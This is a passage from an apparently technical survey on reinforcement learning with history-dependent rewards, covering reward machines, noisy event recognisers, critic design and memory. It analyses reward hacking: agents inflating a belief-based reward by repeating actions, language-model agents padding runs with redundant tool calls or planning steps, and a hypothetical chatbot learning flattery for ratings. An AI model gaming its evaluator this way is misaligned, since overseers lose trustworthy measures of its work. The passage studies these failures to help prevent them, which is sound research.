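The agents dug repeatedly in one cell because a faulty belief misled them about the past. This looks like reward hacking, but the cell, rated 0.3, contains pyrite, so the extra digs earned nothing. Li and colleagues trained every agent on the true reward and used the belief only as part of the agent's input.

In the kitchen task, the agent strictly still had an incentive to go in, because it was rewarded only if the kitchen was really clean. The paper attributes the failure to the inflated belief removing this incentive. However, Li and colleagues also prove that the choice of recogniser can't change the best policy, since its output is calculated from a history the agent already has. In the mining task, the agents received that history as a marker for each cell they had already dug, and in the kitchen as a recurrent network's summary of their past observations.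 A good policy was therefore available in principle, but the misleading belief made it harder to learn.

This can happen with the mining agent because it estimates future reward by averaging its estimates for each machine state, weighted by its belief in that state. A higher belief in "has gold" gives more weight to the estimates for that state, whether or not the robot has any gold. At the traffic light, the delayed penalty probably contributes. The memory state is supposed to connect the penalty to the crossing that caused it, but under hard guessing the memory state doesn't change at the crossing.

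In both cases the evaluator is right but the learner has poor information about the past, so the problem is closer to missing information than to wrong judgment.

### When the belief sets the reward

Outside a simulator, true rewards may not be available during training, so the designer may have to calculate the reward from the same fallible record. Parac and colleagues do this in Prob-IRM, a method that learns a reward machine from noisy event readings and trains a policy with it. They update the belief independently at each step, as above. If success pays 1 and irrecoverable failure pays −1, the reward for a step is

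$$\tilde r_t=\big[b_{t+1}(u_A)-b_t(u_A)\big]-\big[b_{t+1}(u_R)-b_t(u_R)\big],$$

where $u_A$ is the machine state for success and $u_R$ the one for failure.

Without discounting, the terms cancel when we add them up over a run, so if both beliefs start at zero, the judged return is the final belief in success minus the final belief in failure. The evaluators of Lang and colleagues also score what probably happened, but here the agent can raise the belief by repeating an action.

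If the mining robot were rewarded this way, going to the depot after $k$ digs in the 0.3 cell would earn $1-0.7^k$. If the estimate of 0.3 is correct, the true return would average 0.3 however often the robot dug. Digging carries no penalty in this environment apart from the delay, so with $\gamma=0.99$ and no other cell within reach, the best policy would be to dig ten times.

The problem would be worse in the kitchen. Opening the door carries a penalty of 0.05, and so does each chore. Two chores need doing on average, so, ignoring discounting, an agent that cleans the kitchen earns about 0.85, while one that waits outside for ten steps and then leaves the house would have a judged return of about 0.95 but a true return of 0.04. The behaviour would look the same as in the experiment, but now it would be reward hacking, and training would reinforce it.

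In an example from Parac and colleagues, an agent pushes against a wall beside the coffee machine, so it stays on the same square and gets the same 65 per cent reading each time. Its belief that it has coffee rises from 65 per cent to 88 per cent and then to 96 per cent. This belief would build up even in an ordinary corridor, where false alarms alone from the 99 per cent sensor would bring the average to about 49 per cent after 100 steps.

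Three features of Prob-IRM might limit what an agent gains from this. One is that an episode ends once the combined belief in success and failure reaches 0.5. But "has coffee" is neither success nor failure, so the agent can raise that belief to any level without ending the episode, and then step into the office.

Another is the shaping term. To speed up learning, Parac and colleagues add a reward for progress through the machine,

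$$\gamma\,\Phi(b_{t+1})-\Phi(b_t),$$

where $\Phi(b)$ is the average potential of the machine states under the belief, and states closer to success have a higher potential. Over $T$ steps this adds up to $\gamma^T\Phi(b_T)-\Phi(b_0)$, so moving the belief back and forth earns nothing extra. Raising the belief and keeping it high still pays.

In their reward machine for the coffee task, "no coffee yet" and "has coffee" both have a potential of 3, and success has a potential of 4. The first two are equal because the reward machine allows for coffee and office on the same square, so both are one transition from success. Repeated readings at the coffee machine therefore bring no immediate shaping reward. But if the agent then goes to the office and ends with belief $b$ in success, it receives $b$ from the belief-based reward and, ignoring discounting, another $b$ from shaping, so shaping doubles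 the reward for a false belief. With $\gamma=0.99$, shaping also subtracts about 0.03 for each extra step, which isn't enough to remove the incentive. If the office sensor is reliable, the best number of readings before leaving the coffee machine is four, with or without shaping.

The last feature relies on Prob-IRM's assumption that the agent learns for certain at the end of an episode whether it completed the task. Prob-IRM compares this outcome with the final belief and learns a new machine if the average error exceeds a threshold, 0.6 in the experiments. If an episode ends with a belief of 0.9 that the task is complete when it isn't, the error is $-\ln 0.1$, or about 2.3. Regular exploitation would therefore probably trigger relearning, which might replace the machine but wouldn't correct the reward the agent had already received. And if a supervisor can reliably tell whether the task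 is complete, the designer could directly reward the agent for completing it.

### Results with noisy sensors

One test by Parac and colleagues suggests that the inflated beliefs can affect performance, although they report little practical effect in their experiments. When three sensors in the coffee task were noisy, agents did better with a learned machine than with the correct hand-written one. In the hand-written machine, small errors gradually raised the belief that the agent had succeeded, which could end episodes too early. This belief grew more slowly in the learned machine.

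It is also unclear whether the paper's returns come from actual task completion or from the belief. If they come from the belief, an agent that had learned to inflate the belief would look successful.

To learn the machine, Prob-IRM samples ten possible event sequences from each noisy run and searches for a simple machine that explains most of them. It was tested against recurrent PPO, which received the same noisy readings but no machine, in two settings:

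- In OfficeWorld, Prob-IRM usually came close to an agent with a hand-written machine. Recurrent PPO failed to solve any of the three tasks reliably, even with perfect sensors.
- In WaterWorld, where the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a given order, Prob-IRM solved all three tasks. Recurrent PPO learned two of them more slowly and made no progress on the third.

Since recurrent PPO failed in OfficeWorld even without noise, its main difficulty there was learning what to remember. Its memory was a small network with 32 units, so the result is weak evidence about large language models.

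Prob-IRM performed worse on longer tasks. When a sensor reading was 80 per cent reliable, agents could learn to visit up to three places in sequence. Performance began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. If each real event has an 80 per cent chance of appearing in a sampled sequence, all five appear in only $0.8^5$, or 33 per cent, of sequences.

### Machines that foundation models write and read

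Large pretrained models can now write the machine and recognise its events, two jobs that used to need an expert. They are more reliable at writing the machine.

Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, had GPT-4o write reward machines from task descriptions, along with the code that detects the events. A second model criticised each draft, and a person could step in. People made corrections in three of the seven groups of environments:

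- In one task, the machine had no transition for dropping a key, so the memory state would still have been "has key" after the agent had lost it.
- Another machine gave too few intermediate rewards for the agent to learn from.
- In the robot-arm tasks, the rewards led the agent to grasp an object without moving it to its destination, and a person had to rescale them.

The dropped key is an error in the record, but the grasping is an error of judgment, since a perfect record of the robot's actions would have left the incentive unchanged. Correcting an error in the record can also create an error of judgment. If the agent earned 0.1 for picking up the key and lost nothing for dropping it, it could pick up and drop the key forever to collect more reward. The corrected machine therefore subtracts 0.1 when the agent loses the key.

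Creus Castanyer and colleagues also had open models write reward machines for 1,000 grid tasks. Larger models wrote correct ones more often, but another language model judged correctness, so the scores include that judge's mistakes.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, measured the two jobs separately, using the open model Gemma-4-31B for both. Gemma wrote machines equivalent to expert-written ones in 114 of 120 runs and malformed ones in the other six. It succeeded in all 120 runs when it received the correct list of events.

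Its accuracy at recognising events in images varied much more. On a simple grid of coloured shapes, it was right 99.6 per cent of the time. In a simulated scene with a robot arm, its accuracy was 99.3 per cent for "the cube is in the drawer", 74.6 per cent for "the drawer is open" and 59.0 per cent for "the window is fully open". The window was fully open in 36.1 per cent of the images, so always answering "no" would have been more accurate, at 63.9 per cent.

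To limit the damage, Parac, Ardon and colleagues use a fuller belief update. It takes into account how often the recogniser misses each event or reports it falsely, so an unreliable reading changes the belief less. It also uses known constraints, such as that the agent must unlock a drawer before opening it. The table gives the share of robot-arm tasks that agents completed with each method, and with the true events:

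| Task | Hard guesses | Independent updates | Fuller belief | True events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put cube in drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Independent updating was no better than hard guessing on any of these tasks, so replacing a guess with a probability didn't help on its own. The fuller belief matched the true events on three tasks but fell well short on the one that requires recognising a closed drawer and window.

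Small error rates can also matter. When Parac, Ardon and colleagues flipped 2 per cent of the event labels in the grid world, success with hard guesses fell from 0.99 to 0.55 on one task and from 0.95 to 0.70 on another. With the fuller belief, success was 0.79 on the first task and 0.85 on the second.

The fuller update still assumes that errors in successive images are independent given the true events. That assumption is doubtful here, because the vision model labelled only every tenth image of the robot arm and the labels in between were interpolated. If a misleading camera angle produces the same error ten times, the update can count the errors as ten independent pieces of evidence.

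In these experiments the belief did set the reward, so an agent could in principle have learned to exploit the recogniser's mistakes, but it had little opportunity to do so. The robot-arm agents learned from a fixed set of recorded runs and couldn't seek out scenes that the recogniser misread. Parac, Ardon and colleagues also chose the best saved version of each agent by its performance in the environment, which would tend to discard versions that had learned the wrong behaviour. Only the grid-world agents learned by live trial and error, and their event classifier was almost perfect. The experiments therefore didn't test the combination most likely to produce exploitation, which is live training against an unreliable recogniser whose belief sets the reward.

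## What should the critic see when the reward depends on history?

Recurrent PPO, the comparison method in the noisy-sensor experiments, trains two networks together, a policy (or actor) and a critic. The critic predicts future reward, and training compares the result of each action with that prediction. If the critic lacks the relevant part of the history, training can credit the wrong actions, even if the policy has all the information it needs.

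### How a critic assigns credit

Let $\hat V(x_t)$ be the critic's prediction of the future return from its input $x_t$ at step $t$. An action's advantage is how much better it does than expected. The simplest estimate of it is the one-step error

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma\hat V(x_{t+1})-\hat V(x_t).$$

Training makes actions with a positive estimate more likely and actions with a negative estimate less likely. The last term is a baseline. The middle term stands in for all the rewards the agent has yet to receive, which is called bootstrapping.

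*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) combines the errors of many steps:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1.$$

With $\lambda=0$, this is the one-step error. With $\lambda=1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, which leaves the full observed return minus the baseline. That estimate is noisy but unbiased, however inaccurate the critic is. The one-step estimate is usually much less noisy, but biased unless the critic is exactly right. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives $\lambda=0.95$ as a common starting point.

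### One prediction for two situations

Suppose the office agent observes whether it has coffee, but its critic observes only the current square. For simplicity, we ignore discounting and let the agent choose only its first move from (4,6). In half the runs it goes left, fetches coffee, comes back and walks down to the office for a reward of 1. In the other half it walks straight down and earns 0.

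The agent has coffee on half of its arrivals at the office, so the critic predicts 0.5 at (4,5), one step from the office, whether or not the agent has coffee. All runs pass through (4,5) and earn nothing before it, so bootstrapping gives the other squares a value of 0.5 too, including the coffee machine.

| Action | Correct advantage | One-step estimate | Full return minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
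| First move left, towards coffee | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| First move down, without coffee | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Step into office with coffee | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Step into office without coffee | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The one-step estimate assigns all credit and blame to the final step, where the agent had nothing left to decide, and none to the earlier choice that determined the reward.

A small penalty can reverse the direction of learning. If the detour carries a penalty of 0.1, the coffee run is worth 0.9 and the direct walk is still worth 0. The critic's prediction at (4,6) and at the coffee machine falls to 0.45. The one-step estimates are then −0.1 for going left and +0.05 for going down, so training makes the agent less likely to fetch coffee. Going left has the lower estimate whatever share of runs currently fetch coffee, so training pushes the agent towards never fetching any.

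Setting $\lambda=0.95$ mostly corrects the error on such a short errand. With the same predictions, the estimates become about +0.37 for left and −0.43 for down. But if the office were 100 steps away, the final reward would have a weight below 0.01 in the credit for the first move. The estimates would then be about −0.05 for left and +0.05 for down, which again favours skipping the coffee.

More training data would not help, because 0.5 is the correct average for the square. In *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards*, Han, Ren and colleagues (2021) call this problem fixed point bias. They study rewards that arrive every few steps and depend on everything the agent did since the last one. In one of their examples, a critic that sees only the current state and action misleads training even when the policy is already optimal. They prove that a critic that sees all the steps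 since the last reward has a single fixed point, the correct one.

To make that larger critic easier to train, Han and colleagues split its prediction into a history part and a current-step part, and only the current-step part affects the policy's updates. This relies on the assumption that history never changes which continuation is better. The coffee task violates that assumption, because walking into the office is better than standing still only if the agent has coffee.

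A developer can test for missing history without knowing what is missing. In *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) compare a bootstrapped critic with one trained on full observed returns. They prove that the two kinds of estimate always agree in a Markov decision process and almost always differ in a broad class of partially observable environments. In the coffee example without the detour cost, the bootstrapped values are 0.5 everywhere, while averaging observed returns gives 1 at the coffee machine, 2/3 at (4,6) and 0.5 at (4,5).

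### A wrong baseline adds only noise

If training uses the full observed return, the critic supplies only the baseline. Let $b$ be its prediction after history $h$. The baseline's average effect on the policy's update is

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid h)\,b\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid h)=b\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid h)=b\,\nabla 1=0,$$

because the probabilities of the actions always add up to 1. The result holds for any $b$ that does not depend on the chosen action, including the critic's mistaken 0.5.

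The mistake still slows learning. Suppose an agent with coffee had two equally good ways into the office. Whichever one it happened to take would get an undeserved +0.5 and become more likely, and these pushes would cancel out only over many runs.

In *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) prove that full returns give an unbiased gradient estimate even when observations and rewards depend on the entire history. Their method trains the policy and its memory together, without a critic. Its results fluctuated during training, especially in the navigation tasks, as expected when gradients are estimated from noisy full returns. A critic could reduce the noise, but Kar and colleagues note that nobody knows how to learn one efficiently over full histories, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time.

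### Why the true state is not enough

In a simulator, the critic can use information that the policy will lack after training. Robotics developers often give the critic the simulator's true state, an arrangement called asymmetric actor-critic. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2022) shows that a critic that sees only the true state is generally biased if the policy uses history.

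One of their tasks, Heaven-Hell, shows why. The agent can visit a priest to learn which side of a fork leads to heaven and which to hell before choosing between them. The simulator's state includes the agent's position and the side heaven is on, but not whether the agent has visited the priest. If heaven is worth 1 and hell −1, an agent that has visited the priest can expect 1 at the fork, while one that has to guess can expect 0. The state-only critic must predict the same value for both, so its predictions can't reflect the benefit of the visit.

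The general proof compares two histories that leave the same uncertainty about the true state but lead the agent to act differently. The values of these histories can differ, but the state-only predictions have the same average after both, so if the values differ, that average is wrong for at least one history. Often a state doesn't have a single well-defined value, because the agent can reach it after histories of any length and the average over those histories depends on which ones training includes.

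Baisero and Amato therefore give the critic both the history $h$ and the state $s$. They prove that

$$V^\pi(h)=\mathbb{E}_{s\mid h}\big[V^\pi(h,s)\big],$$

so the extra information averages out to the value that the policy's update requires. They tested the critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs per method:

| Tasks | History only | State only | History and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven-Hell (two versions) | Failed | Failed | Learned |
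| Shopping (two versions) | Learned | Slow and suboptimal | Better than both |
| Car-Flag | Failed | Learned | Learned |
| Cleaner | Learned | Collapsed during training | Learned |
| Memory-Four-Rooms (two versions) | Learned | Failed | Learned |

The history-only critic is also unbiased in theory, but it failed on three tasks. Baisero and Amato attribute the failures to how hard it is to learn a useful summary of the history. Adding the state therefore seems to help mainly by making the critic easier to train.

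### Reusing the policy's memory

Most agents act on a limited memory $z$ instead of the full history. In *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) bound the error of a critic that receives only $z$, and of one that also receives the true state. The bound for the critic without the state includes a term for aliasing, which occurs when histories that imply different things about the state lead to the same memory. This term is $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of the distances between the belief based on the memory and the belief based on the full history. Giving the critic the state removes this term and a similar one in the bound on the policy's performance.

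In the coffee example, the full history shows for certain whether there is coffee, but a memory without the coffee bit gives only a 50 per cent chance, so the distance is 0.5. With $\gamma=0.9$, one such step adds 10 to the bound, which is already the largest possible return when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The theorem is therefore more useful for locating the error than for predicting its size. Lambrechts and colleagues also warn that a different error may grow, because the policy's update must now fit advantages that depend on a state the policy can't observe. Their analysis covers linear critics and a memory with a fixed update rule.

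A critic over history and state normally needs its own recurrent network to summarise the history. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, remove that network by giving the critic the true state $s$ and the policy's memory $z$, and prove that this loses no information the critic needs. The policy chooses its action from $z$ alone, the environment's response depends only on $s$ and the action, and the next memory depends only on $z$, the action and the new observation. The pair $(s,z)$ therefore fixes the probabilities of everything that follows. The memory alone would not, because the same memory can occur in different states.

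They tested the idea on a simulated drone that had to use its camera to catch another drone within ten seconds. One arena was open, and the other had a wall that could hide the target. Over 20 runs per critic in each arena, the memory-state critic learned faster than the history-state critic and did at least as well by the end. The memory-state critic did about as well as the biased state-only critic in the open arena and only marginally better in the arena with the wall, so the bias evidently did little harm in this task.

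Another critic, which received the state, the current image and the previous action, failed in both arenas. Louette and colleagues attribute this to its lack of history. That can't be the whole explanation, because the state-only critic had even less information and learned well.

### When the evaluator has the memory

The theorems on asymmetric critics concern hidden states of the environment and assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action. They still apply if we treat the evaluator's memory $u$, such as the state of a reward machine, as part of the state, because the reward is then Markovian in $(s,u)$. The memory-state critic should therefore receive $s$, $u$ and $z$. If none of these inputs contains the coffee bit, the critic again predicts 0.5 at (4,5) regardless of that bit's value. The critic also has the Heaven-Hell problem if it doesn't receive $z$.

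A critic that reads the policy's full history can be unbiased without seeing $u$. If a judge uses a hidden rubric, for example, the policy can't act on that rubric. The right prediction for the policy's update is therefore an average over the possible rubrics, and the rubric's effect on individual scores is noise. A language model is in this situation when its critic reads the same complete text. If developers trim the text that both read, aliasing can return.

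Developers can also show the critic only part of the evaluator's memory. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gradient stays unbiased when the critic receives, along with the history, any signal that depends on the current state. For a judge that keeps running notes, the signal could be some of its notes so far. It could not be the final verdict, which depends on the agent's later actions. A critic with the verdict could predict the return perfectly, so the return minus the baseline would be 0 for every action and the policy would learn nothing.

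These are inferences from the theory, because the experiments used hidden environment states, not a judge's memory. They also concern only how accurately training credits actions with the judged return. If the judge rewards every arrival after the first coffee, a critic that sees the record will learn that walking in and out is valuable, and may help the policy find the exploit sooner. The next section examines the separate change of adding the record to the policy's input.

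### Training without a critic

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method for training language models, uses no critic. The model produces several responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\sigma_R},$$

where $R_i$ is its score and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. If four of eight coffee runs succeed, each successful run gets +1 and each failed run gets −1. Training uses the final scores themselves, so no critic's prediction can bias the credit for earlier actions. The drawback is that every step of a run gets the same credit, including pointless ones.

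The method has its own bias, which *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) links to prompt difficulty. The paper reweights prompts to compensate.

History can also cause trouble when developers compare individual steps to assign credit more precisely. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) groups steps from different runs that share the same environment state. In the coffee task, such a group at (4,5) would mix agents with and without coffee, and its average would again be 0.5. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared advantage estimates from such groups with estimates from steps that shared both state and history, and found notable differences. The differences were larger when every step of a run got the same advantage.

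Steps with identical histories were too rare to train on alone, so He et al. also use groups that share only part of the history, and give more weight to those that share more. This improved results on simulated household and shopping tasks. Because the group average is only a baseline for an observed return, most of the error should act as noise, by the argument above, rather than as bias, which is how they describe it. The improvement may therefore come largely from reducing that noise.

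Dropping the critic does not fix errors in the judge. With the faulty coffee evaluator, GRPO would still reinforce walking in and out of the office. Zhao and colleagues' trailer-editing agent also learned from comparisons within groups of runs, and it still filled its runs with redundant tool calls.

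## Does adding history to the learner's state stop the exploitation?

Adding history to the learner's state does not generally stop the exploitation. It gives the learner more information about what the evaluator rewards, which helps the learner raise the judged return. The true return improves only where it agrees with the judged return. The language models that padded their solutions with planning steps did so even though they could already read their entire history. But memory does end some exploits, because it can enable the learner to use a legitimate alternative that earns more reward.

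### More memory, higher judged return

Let $\Pi_0$ be the set of memoryless policies and $\Pi_1$ the set of history-dependent ones. A memoryless policy is just a history-dependent policy that ignores the past, so $\Pi_1$ contains all of $\Pi_0$. If $\hat J(\pi)$ is a policy's average judged return, then

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi_1}\hat J(\pi)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi_0}\hat J(\pi).$$

Nothing similar holds for the average true return $J$. Let $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ be the policies with the highest judged return in the two sets, and let $E(\pi)=\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)$ be the amount by which the evaluator overestimates a policy. Then

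$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_0)=\big[\hat J(\pi_1)-\hat J(\pi_0)\big]-\big[E(\pi_1)-E(\pi_0)\big].$$

The first bracket can't be negative, so the true return falls exactly when the overestimate grows by more than the judged return does. If the evaluator scores every policy correctly, $E$ is always zero and adding memory can't lower the true return. If its error never exceeds $\varepsilon$ in either direction, the true return can fall by at most $2\varepsilon$.

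These points apply to optimal policies, which training may not find. Learning also takes longer with a larger state, so in practice a learner may get a lower judged return with history in its state than without it.

### Two moves, three cases

In our own example, an episode has one state and two moves, each either $a$ or $b$. The learner sees the same thing before both moves, so a memoryless policy can choose only the probability $p$ of playing $a$. The judge gives a reward of 1 for $ab$, 0.6 for $aa$ and 0 otherwise. Under the intended standard, $aa$ is worth 1 and every other sequence 0.

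The memoryless learner's judged return is

$$0.6\,p^2+p(1-p)=p-0.4\,p^2,$$

which rises all the way to $p=1$. It therefore plays $aa$, with a judged return of 0.6 and a true return of 1. If the learner can also see its previous move, it plays $ab$, and the judged return rises to 1 while the true return falls to 0. (A counter showing which move it is on would have the same effect.) The lack of memory had protected the true return by accident.

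If the judge's payments are the intended values, the same memory raises the true return from 0.6 to 1.

Memory can also stop an exploit. Suppose that only $ab$ has any true value, and that the judge correctly gives it a reward of 1 but also gives $bb$ a reward of 0.6. The memoryless learner's judged return is $(1-p)(0.6+0.4p)$, which is highest at $p=0$, so it plays $bb$. With memory, the learner can reliably play $ab$ for the higher reward, so it switches even though the judge still overrates $bb$.

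| Judge pays | True value | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for $ab$, 0.6 for $aa$ | 1 for $aa$ | $aa$: judged 0.6, true 1 | $ab$: judged 1, true 0 |
| 1 for $ab$, 0.6 for $aa$ | Same as the judge | $aa$: judged 0.6, true 0.6 | $ab$: judged 1, true 1 |
| 1 for $ab$, 0.6 for $bb$ | 1 for $ab$ | $bb$: judged 0.6, true 0 | $ab$: judged 1, true 1 |

In every row the judged return rises from 0.6 to 1, so a developer who watches only that number can't distinguish the three cases. Withholding memory is an unreliable defence because it blocks only exploits that need memory. A learner without memory could just as easily exploit a judge that gave a reward of 1 for $bb$.

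### Counting visits

Augmentation has worked best where the reward is useful but depends on something the agent can't observe. One example is an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states that keeps an agent searching when the task itself rarely gives a reward. A common version gives $\beta/\sqrt{N(s)}$ for entering state $s$, where $N(s)$ counts the visits so far and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus for the tenth visit to a state is about a third of the bonus for the first. The agent observes the state but not the count, so the bonus is non-Markovian relative to its observations.

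*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) introduces SOFE, a method that adds the whole table of counts to the agent's input. Each step raises one count by one, so the next counts depend only on the current counts and the new state, and the bonus becomes Markovian. The coffee task needed only one extra bit, but the table for the paper's 32-by-32 mazes has 1,024 entries.

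In one maze, the agent earned the task reward only by reaching a goal 75 well-chosen moves away. Agents trained on that reward alone never earned it. Three of the four learning algorithms came close to the best possible result, but only when they had both the bonus and the counts. One of the three used a recurrent network and could in principle have learned to count for itself, so an explicit record can help even a learner that has memory. The task reward is the true return here, so adding the counts improved the true return, not just the bonus the agent collected.

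A second comparison, between SOFE and DeRL on DeepSea, is less clear. DeepSea is a grid task that gets harder as the grid grows, and DeRL trains one policy to explore and another to do the task. On the largest grid, SOFE with the DQN algorithm scored 0.42, and the best version of DeRL scored 0.10. With two other algorithms, SOFE scored below 0.1. On the next largest grid, DeRL with PPO scored 0.63, and SOFE with PPO scored 0.07. The published scores don't include agents that received the bonus but not the counts, so they don't isolate the effect of adding the counts to the state.

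To check that trained agents used the record of visited squares, Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave them a doctored version in which every square but one was marked as visited. The agents headed for the remaining square. They would presumably follow a false record as readily as an accurate one.

Exact counts are impossible when the agent sees images, because nearly every image is new. E3B instead uses a trained network to turn each observation into a vector $\psi$ and gives a reward of $\psi^\top C^{-1}\psi$, where the matrix $C$ accumulates the vectors from the episode, so observations unlike the earlier ones receive a larger reward. E3B alone could solve one set of generated maps, but on a harder set of mazes, agents reached the goal consistently only when their input included $C$ or its diagonal.

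### Memory trained by the reward

When nobody knows which past events matter, the learner can train its own memory. In the method of Kar and colleagues, a memory state $z_t$ follows from the previous memory, the previous action and the new observation through a trainable random rule $\nu$, and the policy $\phi$ chooses an action from $z_t$. With $G_t$ for the sum of rewards from step $t$ onwards, the gradient for an episode of $H$ steps is

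$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{H}G_t\,\big[\nabla\log\nu(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t)+\nabla\log\phi(a_t\mid z_t)\big].$$

Training therefore treats writing to memory like an action, and makes a memory update more likely if high rewards follow it.

They tested the method on five tasks, with a million steps of training and ten random seeds for each:

- a maze whose 11 positions produce only seven different observations
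- a hallway where the agent sees only the nearby walls
- a treatment plan for patients with hidden toxicity and drug resistance
- a machine with hidden wear
- a pole to balance using velocities alone

On all five tasks, the method outperformed two others that train the memory to predict future observations. It also had the highest median on every task in a comparison of the best saved version from each seed. All three methods had memory, so the results show that reward is a good training signal for memory, but they don't measure how much memory improves performance. The convergence proof guarantees only that the gradient shrinks towards zero, which can also happen at a poor policy.

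The reward in those tasks was correct by construction. With the faulty judge from our first two-move case, the same gradient trains the memory to store what the exploit needs. Suppose the learner always starts with $a$, marks its memory with probability $m$, and then plays $b$ if it finds a mark and $a$ if it doesn't. The judged return is $0.6+0.4m$ and the true return is $1-m$, so as the memory becomes more reliable, the judged return rises and the true return falls. Training the memory to predict observations would not teach it to keep the mark, because the observation never changes.

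Kar and colleagues illustrate their setting with a chatbot whose reward is the user's satisfaction, which depends on the whole conversation. The chatbot might learn to use its memory to track what the user wants. If users also gave higher ratings after flattery, it might learn to track which compliments had raised its ratings.

### When agents have memory but can't use it

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained five kinds of network with memory and one without, each with and without exploration bonuses. In their MysteryPath task, the agent must find an invisible path to a visible goal. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode, so an agent that remembers its mistakes can get further each time. The table gives success rates in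 per cent, averaged over ten seeds:

| Network | Goal reward only | With E3B bonus | With pay for known squares | With pay for progress | With pay for progress and E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14 | 18 | 3 | 31 | 18 |
| LSTM | 14 | 17 | 6 | 26 | 18 |
| Mamba-2 | 20 | 34 | 2 | 44 | 31 |
| RetNet | 16 | 56 | 7 | 75 | 61 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17 | 63 | 2 | 67 | 65 |
| No memory | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

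GRU and LSTM are older recurrent networks, and the next three are newer designs for long sequences. The bonus rewards all of them for trying new squares, but the newer networks gained far more from it. The agent without memory did worse with the bonus. It may have pursued novelty at the expense of the goal, though the study reports success rates and not the bonuses agents collected.

Another task needs much less memory. An object near the start shows which way to turn at a distant junction, so one bit is enough. The E3B bonus raised the GRU's score from chance level, 50 per cent, to 92 per cent, and the LSTM's from 50 to 98. The network without memory did no better than chance with or without the bonus.

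MysteryPath also shows that an agent may need history that the reward doesn't depend on. Reaching the goal always gives a reward of 1, so a reward machine with a single ordinary state reproduces the goal reward. That state captures all the history the goal reward depends on, but adding it to the agent's input would provide no information, and the agent can't do well without remembering the path.

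Memory didn't protect the agents from a badly designed reward either. When they also received a tiny reward for stepping back onto squares they had already visited, success fell to between 2 and 7 per cent for all five networks with memory. The agents were stuck on behaviour that was poor even by the judged return, so this wasn't reward hacking in the strict sense. By our calculation, a whole episode of such steps is worth at most about 0.07 after discounting, while reaching the goal even on the last step is worth more than 0.5. Adding E3B brought success back up to 55 per cent for RetNet and 62 per cent for GatedDeltaNet.

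A different problem appears in the last two columns, where the agents were rewarded for progress along the path, which directly taught them what to remember. Adding E3B to this reward lowered success for four of the five networks with memory and left GatedDeltaNet almost unchanged. Malegaonkar and colleagues point out that neither bonus they tested is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

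### Which history to add

Adding only part of the relevant history to the learner's state can leave much of the problem unsolved. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a learner that makes several attempts and receives only the score of its best one. The paper proves that omitting either the running total for the current attempt or the best earlier score from the learner's state can lower the best achievable result.

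Our own calculation shows why. Suppose a safe action adds 0.1 to the current total, and a risky one adds 0.3 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. On a first attempt the safe action is better, since the risky one adds only 0.075 on average. But if an earlier attempt scored 0.2 more than the current total, only the risky action can beat that earlier score.

It can be hard to find out which facts belong in the record. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, prove that data from a fixed policy may never show whether the past matters, however much data is collected. In their example, a freight planner avoids a route for one period after every late delivery on it. The planner's records can't show whether delays persist into the next period, because nothing is shipped on the route then. In three of their four test environments, data from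 the existing policy couldn't distinguish the two candidate models. They provide an algorithm that detects this problem and identifies an experiment that would distinguish the models.

The same applies to a judge. If the learner in the two-move example always plays $aa$, its logs are identical whether the judge would give $ab$ a reward of 1 or 0. Logs from a well-behaved policy are therefore poor evidence that adding memory is safe. A developer can instead submit $ab$ to the judge directly, which is usually easier than experimenting on freight.

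A record can also be hard to maintain. An agent whose state includes the rewards collected so far still needs those rewards after training, or a model that predicts them (*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, 2026). If that model is a learned evaluator, its errors will continue to affect the agent's decisions.

### Memory that carries an exploit forward

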